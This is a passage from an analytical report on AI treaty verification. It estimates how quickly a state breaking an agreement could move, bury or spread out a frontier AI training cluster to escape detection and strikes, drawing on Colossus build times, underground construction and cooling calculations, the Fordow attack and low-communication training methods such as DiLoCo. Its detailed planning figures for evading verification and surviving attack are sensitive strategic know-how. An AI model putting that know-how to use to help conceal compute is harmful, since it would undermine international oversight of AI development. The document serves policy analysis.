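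Announced dates are a poor guide to how quickly data centres are built. In October 2024, the Emirati company Khazna promised a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman within 15 months. Six months later, it gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase alone. Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also shows that Khazna declared the steel structure complete while parts of the site still had no foundations. Developers of nearly 600 American projects, totalling more than 30 gigawatts, said they would open in 2026, but the analytics firm SynMax expects only about 200 projects and 10 gigawatts to open that year. The June 2028 completion date for a new building at Galaxy's Helios campus in Texas, 19 months after its registration, is therefore best treated as a plan. Voltgrid News' *Galaxy Digital Registers $1.3B, 349,594 sq ft Helios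 5 Building in Texas* (2026) puts the building's cost at $1.3 billion.

Electricity causes most of the delay. Builders can put up the shell of a data centre in 18 to 24 months in most American markets, but the national average wait for power is four years, according to figures from the property firm JLL cited in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). Power equipment is also scarce. A large new transformer ordered in 2025 or 2026 commonly takes at least two years to arrive, and the biggest gas turbines can take longer.

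A government could avoid much of that delay, because much of the four-year average is time spent in a queue and it can move its own project to the front. It can also waive permits, or take transformers and turbines meant for somebody else. Simply paying more wouldn't help much, because companies already pay heavily for speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that one year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, and that owners should be willing to pay at least double the usual price of power to open a year sooner. The physical work would still take time, but it can go fairly quickly if a power station is close by. In July 2024 the Memphis utility still marked the main new substation for Colossus on its map as a future project. By May 2025, about ten months later, the substation was delivering 142 megawatts, although planning had started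 before the July map.

### Colossus as a speed record

NVIDIA says that it and xAI built Colossus and its supporting facility in 122 days. Satellite images broadly support this. Epoch AI dates the first visible work to 24 April 2024, 131 days before all 100,000 accelerators were running. Builders had quoted Musk 18 to 24 months, according to *xAI's Memphis Colossus* by Introl.

Much of what xAI needed was in place before the 122 days began. It took over a large building with road access, an appliance factory that Electrolux had opened in 2012 and closed in 2020. A 1.1-gigawatt gas power station stood nearby, as Lockwood notes. But the factory itself had little power. Introl puts the supply at 15 megawatts, and the local utility later attributed only 8 to the old substation. The new cluster needed 139 megawatts for its computing equipment alone. Mobile gas generators made up most of the difference.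 They began arriving in June 2024, and the first accelerators were running within about three months, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. xAI also ran gas turbines before it had formal air permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider this unlikely to be typical, but a government that was already breaking an arms-control agreement would have little reason to wait for permits.

SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, told investors that it brought the first cluster of Colossus 2 online in 91 days (Friedman, 2026, *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*). That count must start partway through the project, because xAI bought the warehouse on 7 March 2025 and Epoch AI puts the first cluster online around 19 October, more than seven months later. Measured from the purchase, Colossus 2 took longer to open than Colossus 1, though its first cluster was nearly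 three times as large.

The cooling at xAI's Colossus 2 was ready before the cluster. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted 119 chillers on the site by 22 August, enough for about 200 megawatts. They estimate that the build took six months, compared with 15 months to reach a similar stage at Abilene. xAI again used existing infrastructure, buying a former power station just across the state border in Mississippi, where regulators let it run turbines for up to a year without a permit.

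Later growth at Colossus 2 has been much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the site grew from 556,000 to 1,112,000 H100-equivalents between 6 April and 15 June 2026, adding more than five reference clusters in ten weeks. Workers had been installing the cooling and turbines for months before that, so this stage took longer than ten weeks to build. Even so, a site already growing at this rate could absorb another reference cluster in about two weeks.

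Mobile turbines made much of this possible, and other builders may struggle to get them. Between March and May 2026, xAI added 19 temporary turbines totalling about 500 megawatts, roughly enough for three reference clusters. In mid-May it had not installed any of the 41 permanent generators that regulators had approved in March. In 2025 its main supplier, Solaris, owned only about 600 megawatts of turbines, about 400 of which were already serving xAI, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. xAI also accounted for two-thirds of Solaris's order book. A state that wanted to copy Colossus at short notice would probably have to seize turbines from other users or keep a stock of its own.

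### Modular data centres

A modular data centre arrives from a factory in large sections. In the containerized version, the manufacturer fits racks, power equipment and cooling pipes into a steel box about the size of a shipping container and tests them before delivery. Other prefabricated designs use bigger pieces, such as a complete electrical room, which crews join on site. Either way, the manufacturer can build the sections while crews prepare the site, and fewer skilled people have to travel there.

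The public evidence on delivery times is mostly advertising. The American builder Giga offers AI-ready data centres in nine months, which it says is less than half the usual time (Eusterman, 2026, *How Giga builds AI-ready data centers in 9 months*). VCI Global plans a 500-megawatt modular platform, beginning with a 5-megawatt installation (Compute Forecast, *VCI Global Galatron*). Neither source is a record of a finished site anywhere near the size of the reference cluster. Given what happened at Ajman, it seems sensible to treat nine months as a best case.

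At 5 megawatts per unit, the reference cluster would need 29 to 33 units if it used H100s. Based on the first cluster at Colossus 2, GB200 racks need about 86 megawatts for the same compute, or 95 to 108 with cooling, so the cluster would need 19 to 22 units. A 1-megawatt container would be easier to move by road, but the state would need about 145 to 165 of them for H100s. Connecting and testing each unit might take days or a few weeks, and crews could work on many at once. This timing is a guess from the rack figures above, because documented commissioning times for large modular AI sites are hard to find.

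There is better evidence for modular power and cooling, because Colossus used both. Its turbines came on trailers, and R&D World reports that factory-built battery units smoothed the uneven load that AI training puts on a power supply. The chillers at Colossus 2 also came as finished units. If 119 chillers can cool 200 megawatts, the reference cluster would need around 80. It would also need nine or ten turbines of 16.5 megawatts, a common size at both sites, with a few spares and a gas supply. This equipment can be in place within months if it is in stock, so a state might gain more from modular power and cooling than from housing its accelerators in prefabricated modules.

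If a state's declared, exposed data centre already consisted of containers, the state could disconnect them and drive them away with the racks still inside. This would save most of the packing and recabling, but the state would still need a site with power for the containers.

### Time ranges for three kinds of destination

These ranges are estimates for the reference cluster. They run from the start of work at the destination to full operation, and they assume that the state already owns the accelerators.

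| Destination | What is already there | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ready space | Building, power and cooling | 1–3 months |
| Industrial site with power | Building and a supply of electricity or gas | 4–12 months |
| Empty land | Nothing | 13 months to 3½ years |

The low end of the range for ready space assumes newer racks, large crews and few breakages. The high end matches the three months that Epoch AI allows for installing servers at Horinger. The range excludes the time needed to create that space, but a state may have done that work years earlier at a spare site.

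The low estimate for an industrial site is 122 days, which is how long Colossus 1 took. A factory that already had a full 150-megawatt supply would not need generators, but crews would still have to install the cooling and electrical equipment, so it might not be much quicker. Colossus 2 took more than seven months. Both sites belong to one unusually fast company, and a less practised builder could easily need a year.

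Only the best projects on empty land are finished in close to 13 months. In the United States, 18 to 30 months is more likely, and Horinger suggests that a Chinese site using Chinese chips could take more than three years. A state building a new site this way would leave its accelerators at the old one until the final weeks. Rivals who watched only for lorries leaving known data centres would therefore get a few weeks' warning of a breakout that had begun a year or more earlier.

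## Building data centres underground

A cluster under enough rock could survive an attack even if rivals knew exactly where it was. Hendrycks and colleagues think that building underground could take three to five times as long as an ordinary build, which looks too high for something the size of the reference cluster. But burial offers limited protection, because electricity, staff and above all heat still have to pass through a few openings.

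### Digging and lining the halls

The quickest method is to dig a pit, build a concrete box in it and cover the box with soil. This might add a few months to an ordinary build. The concrete and soil would protect against drones and most near misses, but a heavy penetrating bomb could go through them. Stopping such a bomb takes tens of metres of rock, so crews have to tunnel into a hillside and excavate halls at the end.

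In hard rock, crews usually drill holes in the tunnel face, blast it, clear the fumes and carry out the rubble. They then secure the new stretch with steel bolts and sprayed concrete, and start again. Once the halls are excavated, crews drain and waterproof them, lay floors, and bring in power cables, cooling pipes and optical fibre. The halls also need a second exit in case of fire.

The reference cluster wouldn't need an enormous cavern. These estimates assume halls 8 metres high and three square metres of floor for each rack and its share of the aisles. The 3,750 racks of air-cooled H100s would need about 180,000 cubic metres, if their transformers, batteries and pumps take up as much floor as the racks. The 660 racks of GB200s would need about 75,000 cubic metres, mostly for power and cooling equipment. Rock takes up about 50% more space once it is broken, so the H100 version would produce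 some 20,000 lorry loads of rubble.

Narrow halls also make it harder to connect the racks. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) notes that copper cables between racks work over about 3 metres, and the usual short-range optical links over about 50. Two rows of H100 racks in a narrow tunnel would stretch for more than a kilometre. Builders would have to either excavate wide halls, which need more support, or buy longer-range optical equipment.

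### Carrying away 150 megawatts

Practically all the electricity that a data centre uses turns into heat, so the reference cluster would have to shed about 150 megawatts. The flow of water or air needed to remove that heat follows from a simple heat balance:

heat removed = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

It takes about 4,186 joules to warm a kilogram of water by 1°C, and about 1,005 to do the same to a kilogram of air. Suppose that water warms by 10°C on its way through the site, or air by 15°C:

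water: 150,000,000 W ÷ (4,186 × 10) = 3,580 kg/s, or 3.6 cubic metres a second

air: 150,000,000 W ÷ (1,005 × 15) = 9,950 kg/s, or 8,300 cubic metres a second

At 2 metres a second, the water would fit through a pipe 1.5 metres across, with a second pipe for the return. Even at 10 metres a second, the air would need 830 square metres of opening to enter, about the cross-section of a dozen two-lane road tunnels, and the same again to leave. Builders would therefore use water to carry the heat out of the mountain. This also works for air-cooled servers, because water-filled coils in the halls can take the heat from the air.

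The water then has to release its heat, which is easiest beside the sea or a large river. Two Norwegian data centres, Lefdal in a former olivine mine and Green Mountain in a former NATO ammunition store, use cold water from the neighbouring fjords. Away from open water, cooling towers could remove the heat by evaporating about 62 litres of water a second, or 5,300 tonnes a day. A dry site would need about as many chillers as the 80 estimated earlier from Colossus 2, and they would have to blow at least the 8,300 cubic metres of air a second mentioned earlier. Towers and chillers both have to stand in the open, and they give off heat that rivals may be able to detect.

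If a site sealed itself during an attack and stored its heat in a reservoir of water, it might keep running through a raid of a few hours, but not through a campaign of several weeks. One day's heat would warm 155,000 cubic metres of water by 20°C, and a tank that size would be twice as big as the GB200 halls.

Burying the power supply as well adds to the heat that must be removed. A gas plant that turns 40 per cent of its fuel into electricity gives off 225 megawatts of waste heat while generating 150, and it needs a constant supply of air. A reactor needs no air but typically gives off about twice as much heat as it produces electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a reactor inside the mountain is at least conceivable. The site would then no longer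 need a power line, but it would have roughly three times as much heat to remove.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres are too large and hot to go underground easily. Ordinary pumps and pipes seem enough to cool the reference cluster if there is a good source of water nearby. But a gigawatt site like New Carlisle would need roughly 30 cubic metres of water a second. Large power stations handle flows like that, but they sit on coasts and big rivers. A state would need a mountain near that much water, which leaves far fewer to choose from.

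### Does burial take three to five times as long?

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that underground construction "can stretch to three to five times longer" than a standard build and so take several more years. They cite no source for the figure and don't explain how they reached it. They do say that cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be much harder than cooling the smaller sites that already exist.

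If building underground takes three to five times as long, the total time depends heavily on how long an ordinary build takes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that American sites with their own generators took 13 months on average, so the same sites would take 39 to 65 months underground. They estimate 24 months for future American projects, which would take 72 to 120 months underground.

The illustrative schedule below for the reference cluster assumes a 500-metre access tunnel, good rock and four crews in the halls. Each crew advances 5 metres a day, a reasonable rate for drilling and blasting, on a face of 75 square metres, and so removes 375 cubic metres a day. The last stage is the 150 days that Epoch AI allows between a finished roof and first operation.

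| Stage | H100 halls | GB200 halls |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, design and bringing in crews | 4 months | 4 months |
| Access tunnel | 3 months | 3 months |
| Excavation of halls | 4 months | 2 months |
| Lining after the last blast | 2 months | 2 months |
| Interior work to first operation | 5 months | 5 months |
| Total | 18 months | 16 months |

That is less than one and a half times the 13-month average, although most of the sites in that average were much bigger than the reference cluster. A fairer comparison is a site the size of New Carlisle. With GB200s, it would need about twelve times the space of the smaller halls, which four crews would take about 20 months to excavate. The whole project would take nearly three years, or 2.6 times the average. More crews could shorten this if the builders had enough tunnels for them to work from.

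Waiting for electricity also narrows the gap between underground and surface construction times. American sites that relied on the grid took 25 months on average, and a state could do most of its digging in that time. Going underground adds the most delay for a builder who already has power.

Real projects seldom go as smoothly as the schedule. Crews run into broken rock or water, and a fault in the only access tunnel can hold up everyone behind it. Dinorwig, a hydroelectric station inside a Welsh mountain, has a machine hall of about the same volume as the H100 halls. The station took ten years to build, from 1974 to 1984, but that included about 16 kilometres of tunnels and work on its reservoirs. Iran says it decided to build its underground enrichment plant at Fordow in 2007, and it began enriching uranium there around the end of 2011. Other governments exposed the project in 2009, and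 Iran changed its plans several times, so the four years it took are also an imperfect guide.

Converting old mines and bunkers is much quicker because the space already exists, as it did for the V-2 factory in the Mittelwerk tunnels. Several companies have converted such sites. A data centre has opened in a working mine in the Dolomites, and the Swedish company Bahnhof plans another in a Second World War bunker, according to headlines in ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026). These projects show that computers can run well underground. They are weaker evidence that frontier training could be done there, because a converted bunker may have room for the racks but lack the 150 megawatts of power and the cooling water they need.

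The reference cluster would take an estimated 6 to 18 months to reach full operation in an existing cavern with power nearby, and 18 months to four years in new halls. A gigawatt site in new halls would probably take three years or more. The multiple of three to five is therefore plausible for a very large project that goes badly, but a state protecting only one reference cluster could finish much faster.

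It could also protect the accelerators before it could use them. In the illustrative schedule, the halls can hold racks after 11 to 13 months, five months before anything runs.

### What Fordow's depth did and did not prevent

The best recent test of deep burial is the American attack on Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow on 21 June 2025. The plant's enrichment halls lie inside a mountain near Qom, under about 80 metres of rock. *Strategic Counterfactual Modeling of Deep-Target Airstrike Systems via Intervention-Aware Spatio-Causal Graph Networks* (2025) uses that depth in its simulation of the attack. Israel had been bombing Iran since 13 June but had no conventional bomb that could reach the halls. The United States used B-2 stealth bombers to drop twelve GBU-57s, penetrating bombs of about 13.6 tonnes each, on Fordow.

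The US bombers aimed at the ventilation shafts. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterwards that Iran had covered two shafts with concrete shortly before the attack. At each shaft, the first bomb removed the cover and the next four were meant to go down into the complex, with a sixth in reserve. Two days later Israel, still unable to reach the halls, bombed the roads leading to the site.

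The depth didn't save the plant. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, soon said that its centrifuges were no longer working, because they were too delicate to have withstood the vibration. But nobody outside Iran could go in to look, and American estimates of how long the attack had set back the nuclear programme as a whole ranged from a few months in an early intelligence assessment to as much as two years from the Pentagon. Inspectors also couldn't account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which Iran may have moved beforehand. Burying the plant had forced the attackers to use a rare weapon and left them unsure how much damage they had done.

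A buried data centre might withstand the shock of bombing better than a buried centrifuge plant, since accelerators have no fast-spinning rotors. But it would be easier to stop without reaching the halls. An attacker could cut the power line or wreck the substation, neither of which requires a bunker-busting bomb. Breaking the cooling pipes or destroying the pumps at the water intake would force the accelerators to shut down within minutes unless the site had stored cooling.

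Blocking the entrances would take longer to have an effect, but training at this scale needs constant repairs. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, training on 100,000 H100s would be interrupted about every half hour. Technicians could live inside the mountain for a while but would eventually run out of spare parts. Teague and colleagues still consider underground sites a likelier way to evade an AI treaty than data centres on the seabed, where hands-on repair is far harder.

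Builders can duplicate these connections by digging several entrances, burying two power cables on different routes and keeping spare transformers in the halls. Each addition takes time and money but gives a rival more to find and hit. An attack on the connections also leaves the accelerators intact, and a crew might replace a stretch of pipe in days or weeks. A rival that had hoped to end the project with one strike would probably have to choose between a long bombing campaign and letting the cluster restart.

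The advantage would also be uneven between the United States and China, the two most likely parties to an exposure agreement. Only the United States is known to have the GBU-57, so the same 80 metres of rock might protect an American cluster from Chinese conventional weapons better than it protected Fordow from American ones. China would have good reason to be wary of a rule based on how long digging takes that didn't account for which buried sites each side could destroy.

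### Hardening after the attacks in the Gulf

In early March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel resumed attacks on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another landed close enough to damage one in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, a loss of power, and water damage from firefighting, according to Chan (2026) in *Iran's revenge*. Chan notes that the fences, guards and cameras at such sites are there to stop intruders, not missiles.

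Within days of the strikes, Amazon said recovery in the Emirates was progressing. *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (Geo News, 2026) reports that six months later the company had given up on restoring several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, while work continued on two other Emirati sites. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports damage in several parts of the Bahrain operation, more than Amazon described in March. The company is now replacing the equipment. Most customers had long since resumed work elsewhere from backups or surviving copies.

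These were general cloud sites that served businesses and governments. Amazon hasn't published their power, and they aren't known to have hosted frontier training, so we can infer little from them about how a very large AI cluster would fare. What happened to them does suggest that exposed data centres are even easier to disable than Hendrycks and colleagues assumed when they wrote about hypersonic missiles. The long outage is weaker evidence about repair times, because a company has little reason to reopen quickly in a war zone.

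The attacks also led the Emirates to reconsider a much larger project, a planned AI campus near Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of capacity on 26 square kilometres. Officials now expect to spread most of it across the country and are considering putting some of it underground, according to a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. The new design is also likely to include interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said that work was progressing as planned, and Reuters couldn't establish how the changes would affect the cost or schedule.

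This project is big enough for frontier training. Its first 200 megawatts, due in 2026, could run about two reference clusters of GB200s, and its 1-gigawatt first phase would be about as large as New Carlisle. But the first phase is planned to stay where it is, with some added protection. Nobody has said how many megawatts would go underground, and a mountain vault for military data could be quite small. The plan isn't yet evidence that a state can bury a frontier cluster, but it does show that a government can have an urgent reason to harden its data centres that is unrelated to AI dominance. Under an exposure agreement, a rival would have to decide whether to believe that reason.

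In October 2026 two American companies, Traysar and Armada, announced that they would explore putting computing modules underground for the US military. Traysar builds underground infrastructure, and its engineers include early employees of SpaceX and the tunnelling firm The Boring Company, according to *'World's First' Subterranean Defense Firm to Build Tunnel-breaching Tech*. It has a truck-based drilling machine called Terminus. Armada makes modular data centres. Its two largest are the 10-megawatt Orion and the 1.77-megawatt Leviathan. ServerNews does not report how deep the combined system would be, how long it would take to bury, or any orders for it.

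One Orion full of GB200s would hold around 10,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the reference cluster. That is enough to run a trained model or adapt one to military use, but far too little for frontier training. The companies talk of linking many buried sites into a network so that no important task depends on a single one. Matching the reference cluster would take 10 or 11 Orions with GB200s, or 14 to 17 with H100s, and each would have to get rid of 10 megawatts of heat. If the cooling water warmed by 10°C, each Orion would need about 240 litres of it a second, and the flow would have to fit through the size of hole Terminus can drill.

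A third company, The Renaissance System, is marketing an underground design for up to 1,000 megawatts of computing equipment on 30 acres, with no need for the grid or municipal water. *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the company hopes for its first deals in Virginia in 2027. The stated capacity is large enough for frontier training, but the heat involved gives some reason to doubt that the design would work at that scale. If the site were cooled by air alone, and the air warmed by 15°C, it would have to release about 55,000 cubic metres of air a second. Spread over all 30 acres, the warm air would rise at nearly half a metre a second, not counting any heat from the generators. The company promotes the design as cheaper, easier to permit and quieter. If such designs become popular, an exposure agreement would have to forbid something that ordinary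 developers want to build.

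## Splitting training across many sites

A state could also leave its accelerators above ground and spread them over so many places that a rival couldn't find or disable them all in time. Dispersal would once have made frontier training impractical, because accelerators training one model exchange enormous amounts of data. Researchers have since cut the traffic between sites a hundredfold or more in some experiments. How much time dispersal saves a state depends mainly on where its accelerators are when it decides to defect.

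### Why training needs fast links

In each training step, the accelerators process a batch of text, predict each next word, and calculate how to adjust every model weight to improve the predictions. The list of adjustments, called the gradient, contains one number for every weight.

A large model doesn't fit on one accelerator. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, counts 16 bytes of memory per weight (or "parameter") in a common training set-up, to store the weight, its gradient and the records that guide later adjustments. A model with one trillion weights therefore needs 16 terabytes, the combined memory of 200 H100s, before any working space. The accelerators exchange intermediate results throughout every training step. According to *InfiniteHBD* (2025), data-centre networks give each accelerator hundreds of gigabits per second (Gbps), and links within small groups reach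 terabits per second. Long-distance lines rarely offer that much, so the accelerators that share one copy of a model normally sit in one building.

Separate copies of the model need to exchange much less data. In data-parallel training, each copy learns from a different part of the batch. At the end of each step, the copies average their gradients and apply the same update, so they stay identical. They can be in different cities if the connection between them can transmit gradients quickly enough. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across neighbouring data-centre buildings, and that NVIDIA tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart.

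### What one exchange costs

A trillion parameters is a realistic size for an example. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, describes a model of about that size. If each number in its gradient takes 2 bytes:

update size = 1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes = 16,000 gigabits

seconds per exchange = 16,000 ÷ link speed in Gbps

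Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) found in *OpenDiLoCo* that exchanging 2-byte numbers did not harm the trained model. The formula assumes that each site sends one full update while receiving another.

The run is also assumed to take about 235,000 training steps, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Over 100 days, that is about 37 seconds of computation per step. The table shows how long the same run would take if the accelerators sat idle during every exchange between sites.

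| Link per site | One exchange | Run with an exchange at every step | Run with an exchange every 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 4.4 hours | 119 years | 245 days |
| 10 Gbps | 27 minutes | 12 years | 115 days |
| 100 Gbps | 160 seconds | 535 days | 101 days |
| 1,000 Gbps | 16 seconds | 144 days | 100 days |
| 10,000 Gbps | 1.6 seconds | 104 days | 100 days |

A good business internet connection, at about 10 Gbps, would be too slow for sites to exchange data at every training step, but exchanging it once every 300 steps would add only about two weeks to training. Distance adds little delay, since a signal crosses 4,800 km of fibre in 24 milliseconds.

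A state with time and money could buy faster lines and keep the ordinary training method. Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites, connected by 4,800 km of new fibre carrying 6 million Gbps. Even if the sites exchanged updates at every step while training a 72-trillion-parameter model, training would take at most 5 per cent longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

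Nobody has built anything that fast, but commercial links are improving. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), an advertisement for a system that the company helped to build, reports a speed of 136,000 Gbps between data centres joined by 83 km of fibre. At that speed, the trillion-parameter update would take about an eighth of a second. Companies have ordinary reasons to want such links, and Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that span regions. A state that could take over a company's cables would need much less time to connect its sites than one that had to lay its own.

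### DiLoCo and the methods that followed

Exchanging updates only every few hundred steps changes the training method, because the copies of the model no longer stay identical. The best-known version is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces DiLoCo's ideas to federated learning, in which many consumer devices train a shared model without handing over their data.

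All sites start each round with the same weights. Each site trains alone for a few hundred steps on its own data, then subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends the difference. A second calculation averages these differences, adds momentum from earlier rounds, and produces the common weights for the next round. With 300 steps in a round, the sites exchange about one three-hundredth as much data as they would if they exchanged it after every step. In the original experiments, rounds of up to 500 steps caused only a small loss of quality.

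The copies drift apart while they train separately, and averaging them doesn't recover everything they learned. This efficiency loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. It extrapolates that trend to a factor of six at 10,000 sites, but calls the extrapolation naive.

Later versions reduce the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues and shortens each number to 4 bits, which cuts traffic a hundredfold compared with ordinary data-parallel training. But the sites still have to keep pace, so one slow or broken site can delay the rest.

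Google's Decoupled DiLoCo removes that weakness. Each group of accelerators trains at its own speed, and a central program merges whatever updates have arrived. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With the chips split into eight groups, training achieved 88 per cent of the useful work possible without failures, compared with 58 per cent for a conventional run that could continue on fewer chips after a failure. The researchers designed the method for hardware faults, but a run that survives the loss of a whole group is also harder to stop with missiles.

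### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

In *Covenant-72B* (March 2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues describe what they call the largest pretraining run to date by collaborators spread around the world. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on servers whose owners could join or leave freely. About 17 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators. In their timing test, connections ran at no more than 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Each round had 20 minutes of computation and 70 seconds of communication, so the accelerators were working 94.5 per cent of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run that trained a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 14 servers, the figure was about 82 per cent.

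The gain came mostly from compression. Each server sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded them to 2 bits, and carried what it hadn't sent into later rounds. If that worked equally well for a trillion-parameter model, a site could send its update over a 10 Gbps line in about 22 seconds instead of 27 minutes.

The finished model did about as well as older models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.1 per cent, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored a few points below Llama 2 on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uncontrolled because the models' data and training recipes differ. Llama 2 also dates from 2023. Another model trained over the internet, the 40-billion-parameter Consilience, scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, about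 what guessing would give.

Google's results are a better guide to what a state could do, because Google used its own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over 2 to 5 Gbps lines, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. In separate tests, the method's average benchmark accuracy was 64.1 per cent, against 64.4 for conventional training. In a simulation of eight data centres, it needed 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth, where conventional training would need 198. Douillard, Rush and colleagues also found that training split across eight groups matched conventional training at up to 9 billion parameters, which suggests that Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 may be too pessimistic for larger models.

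All the low-communication runs are tiny by frontier standards. Covenant-72B took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model. The compute behind such projects has grown about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier training, but Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies may not be able to gather enough accelerators. It thinks the methods would probably work at frontier scale. A state leaving an exposure agreement would already have the accelerators, so Epoch AI's view of the methods is more relevant to that case than its doubts about catching up.

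### Reinforcement learning tolerates distance better

After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic checker scores them, and a training step makes the better attempts more likely. Producing the attempts uses much of the compute but only requires running the model.

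A site that produces attempts needs a recent copy of the weights, but it sends back only text. A long attempt might be 50 kilobytes, while the gradient in the earlier example is 2 terabytes. These sites don't need to communicate with one another, and they can use weights that are two to five steps out of date. They also need less memory. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on about 25 H100s, although the site needs some extra working memory.

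In INTELLECT-2, the company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines to improve a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training. At that ratio, a state could scatter four-fifths of its compute with little loss, and only the remaining fifth would need fast links or a method like DiLoCo. Sending updated weights to each site over a 10 Gbps line would still take 27 minutes, which would be a problem if the weights changed often. Prime Intellect ran its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place, so there is little public evidence on how well scattered training would work for a frontier model.

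### How dispersal changes breakout time

At the end of 2025, the largest site held less than 2 per cent of the world's compute, by Epoch AI's count. If an exposure agreement listed only major sites, a large country might have many smaller ones that its rivals had never inspected. To train one model across them, its government would mainly need software, network capacity and the authority to take over machines from their owners. One to four months seems a reasonable guess for how long this would take a government whose companies already train across several sites. No state has tried it, and engineers would need some of that time to test the method on a small model first.

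A state with all its accelerators on one campus would have to move them first, which takes five to eight weeks if powered space is ready and much longer if it isn't. Spreading them out makes powered space easier to find. If the reference cluster were divided among 50 sites, each would need about 3 megawatts. Many industrial buildings already have that much, so the state could avoid the long wait for a large grid connection. But each site would also need its own cooling system and technicians, and some sites would certainly open late.

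A state that split training across many sites could start at the first few and add the rest as they opened. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a small model on four groups of accelerators and added twelve more groups at intervals. The run took 62 per cent of the usual time, with no clear loss of quality.

### How much compute would survive an attack

Suppose the reference cluster is divided equally among many sites. The average share that survives an attack is:

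surviving share = 1 − (share of sites found × chance of disabling a site once found)

A rival that finds 80 per cent of the sites and disables 90 per cent of those it finds would leave 28 per cent of the compute (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or 28,000 H100-equivalents.

The number of sites isn't in the formula, but it affects the outcome. With a single site, the state has a 72 per cent chance of losing everything. With ten, that chance falls below 4 per cent, if finding one site doesn't help the rival find the others. This assumption favours the defector, since one informer or network map could reveal every site. Smaller sites are also harder to find, because they draw less power and give off less heat.

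Training can also be split across more sites than the rival can attack. The next table assumes that the rival can attack at most 200 sites and again disables 90 per cent of those it attacks. The table stops at 500 sites because each would then have 200 H100s, which have just enough memory to train a trillion-parameter model.

| Number of sites | H100-equivalents at each | Survives if rival finds half | Survives if rival finds 80% | Survives if rival finds all |
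|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 55% | 28% | 10% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 55% | 28% | 10% |
| 500 | 200 | 64% | 64% | 64% |

The limit of 200 is arbitrary, and a major power in a long war could attack many more. A state that spreads its compute over 100 declared sites would gain very little against such a rival. It would need either to keep its sites secret or to have several hundred of them.

Surviving accelerators may also be less useful than the table suggests. If the state used 500 sites and 320 survived, their 64,000 H100-equivalents would train about as well as 21,000 in one place, on Epoch AI's trend. If it used ten sites and the rival found 80 per cent of them, the surviving 28,000 would train about as well as 23,000 in one place. Using 500 sites would therefore more than double the surviving hardware without improving training. But 500 sites would be clearly better if spreading out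 training loses as little efficiency as Google's results suggest, or if the state mostly needs to run models. The rival could also attack the network instead of the sites, which the table doesn't account for.

### Low registration thresholds and their cost

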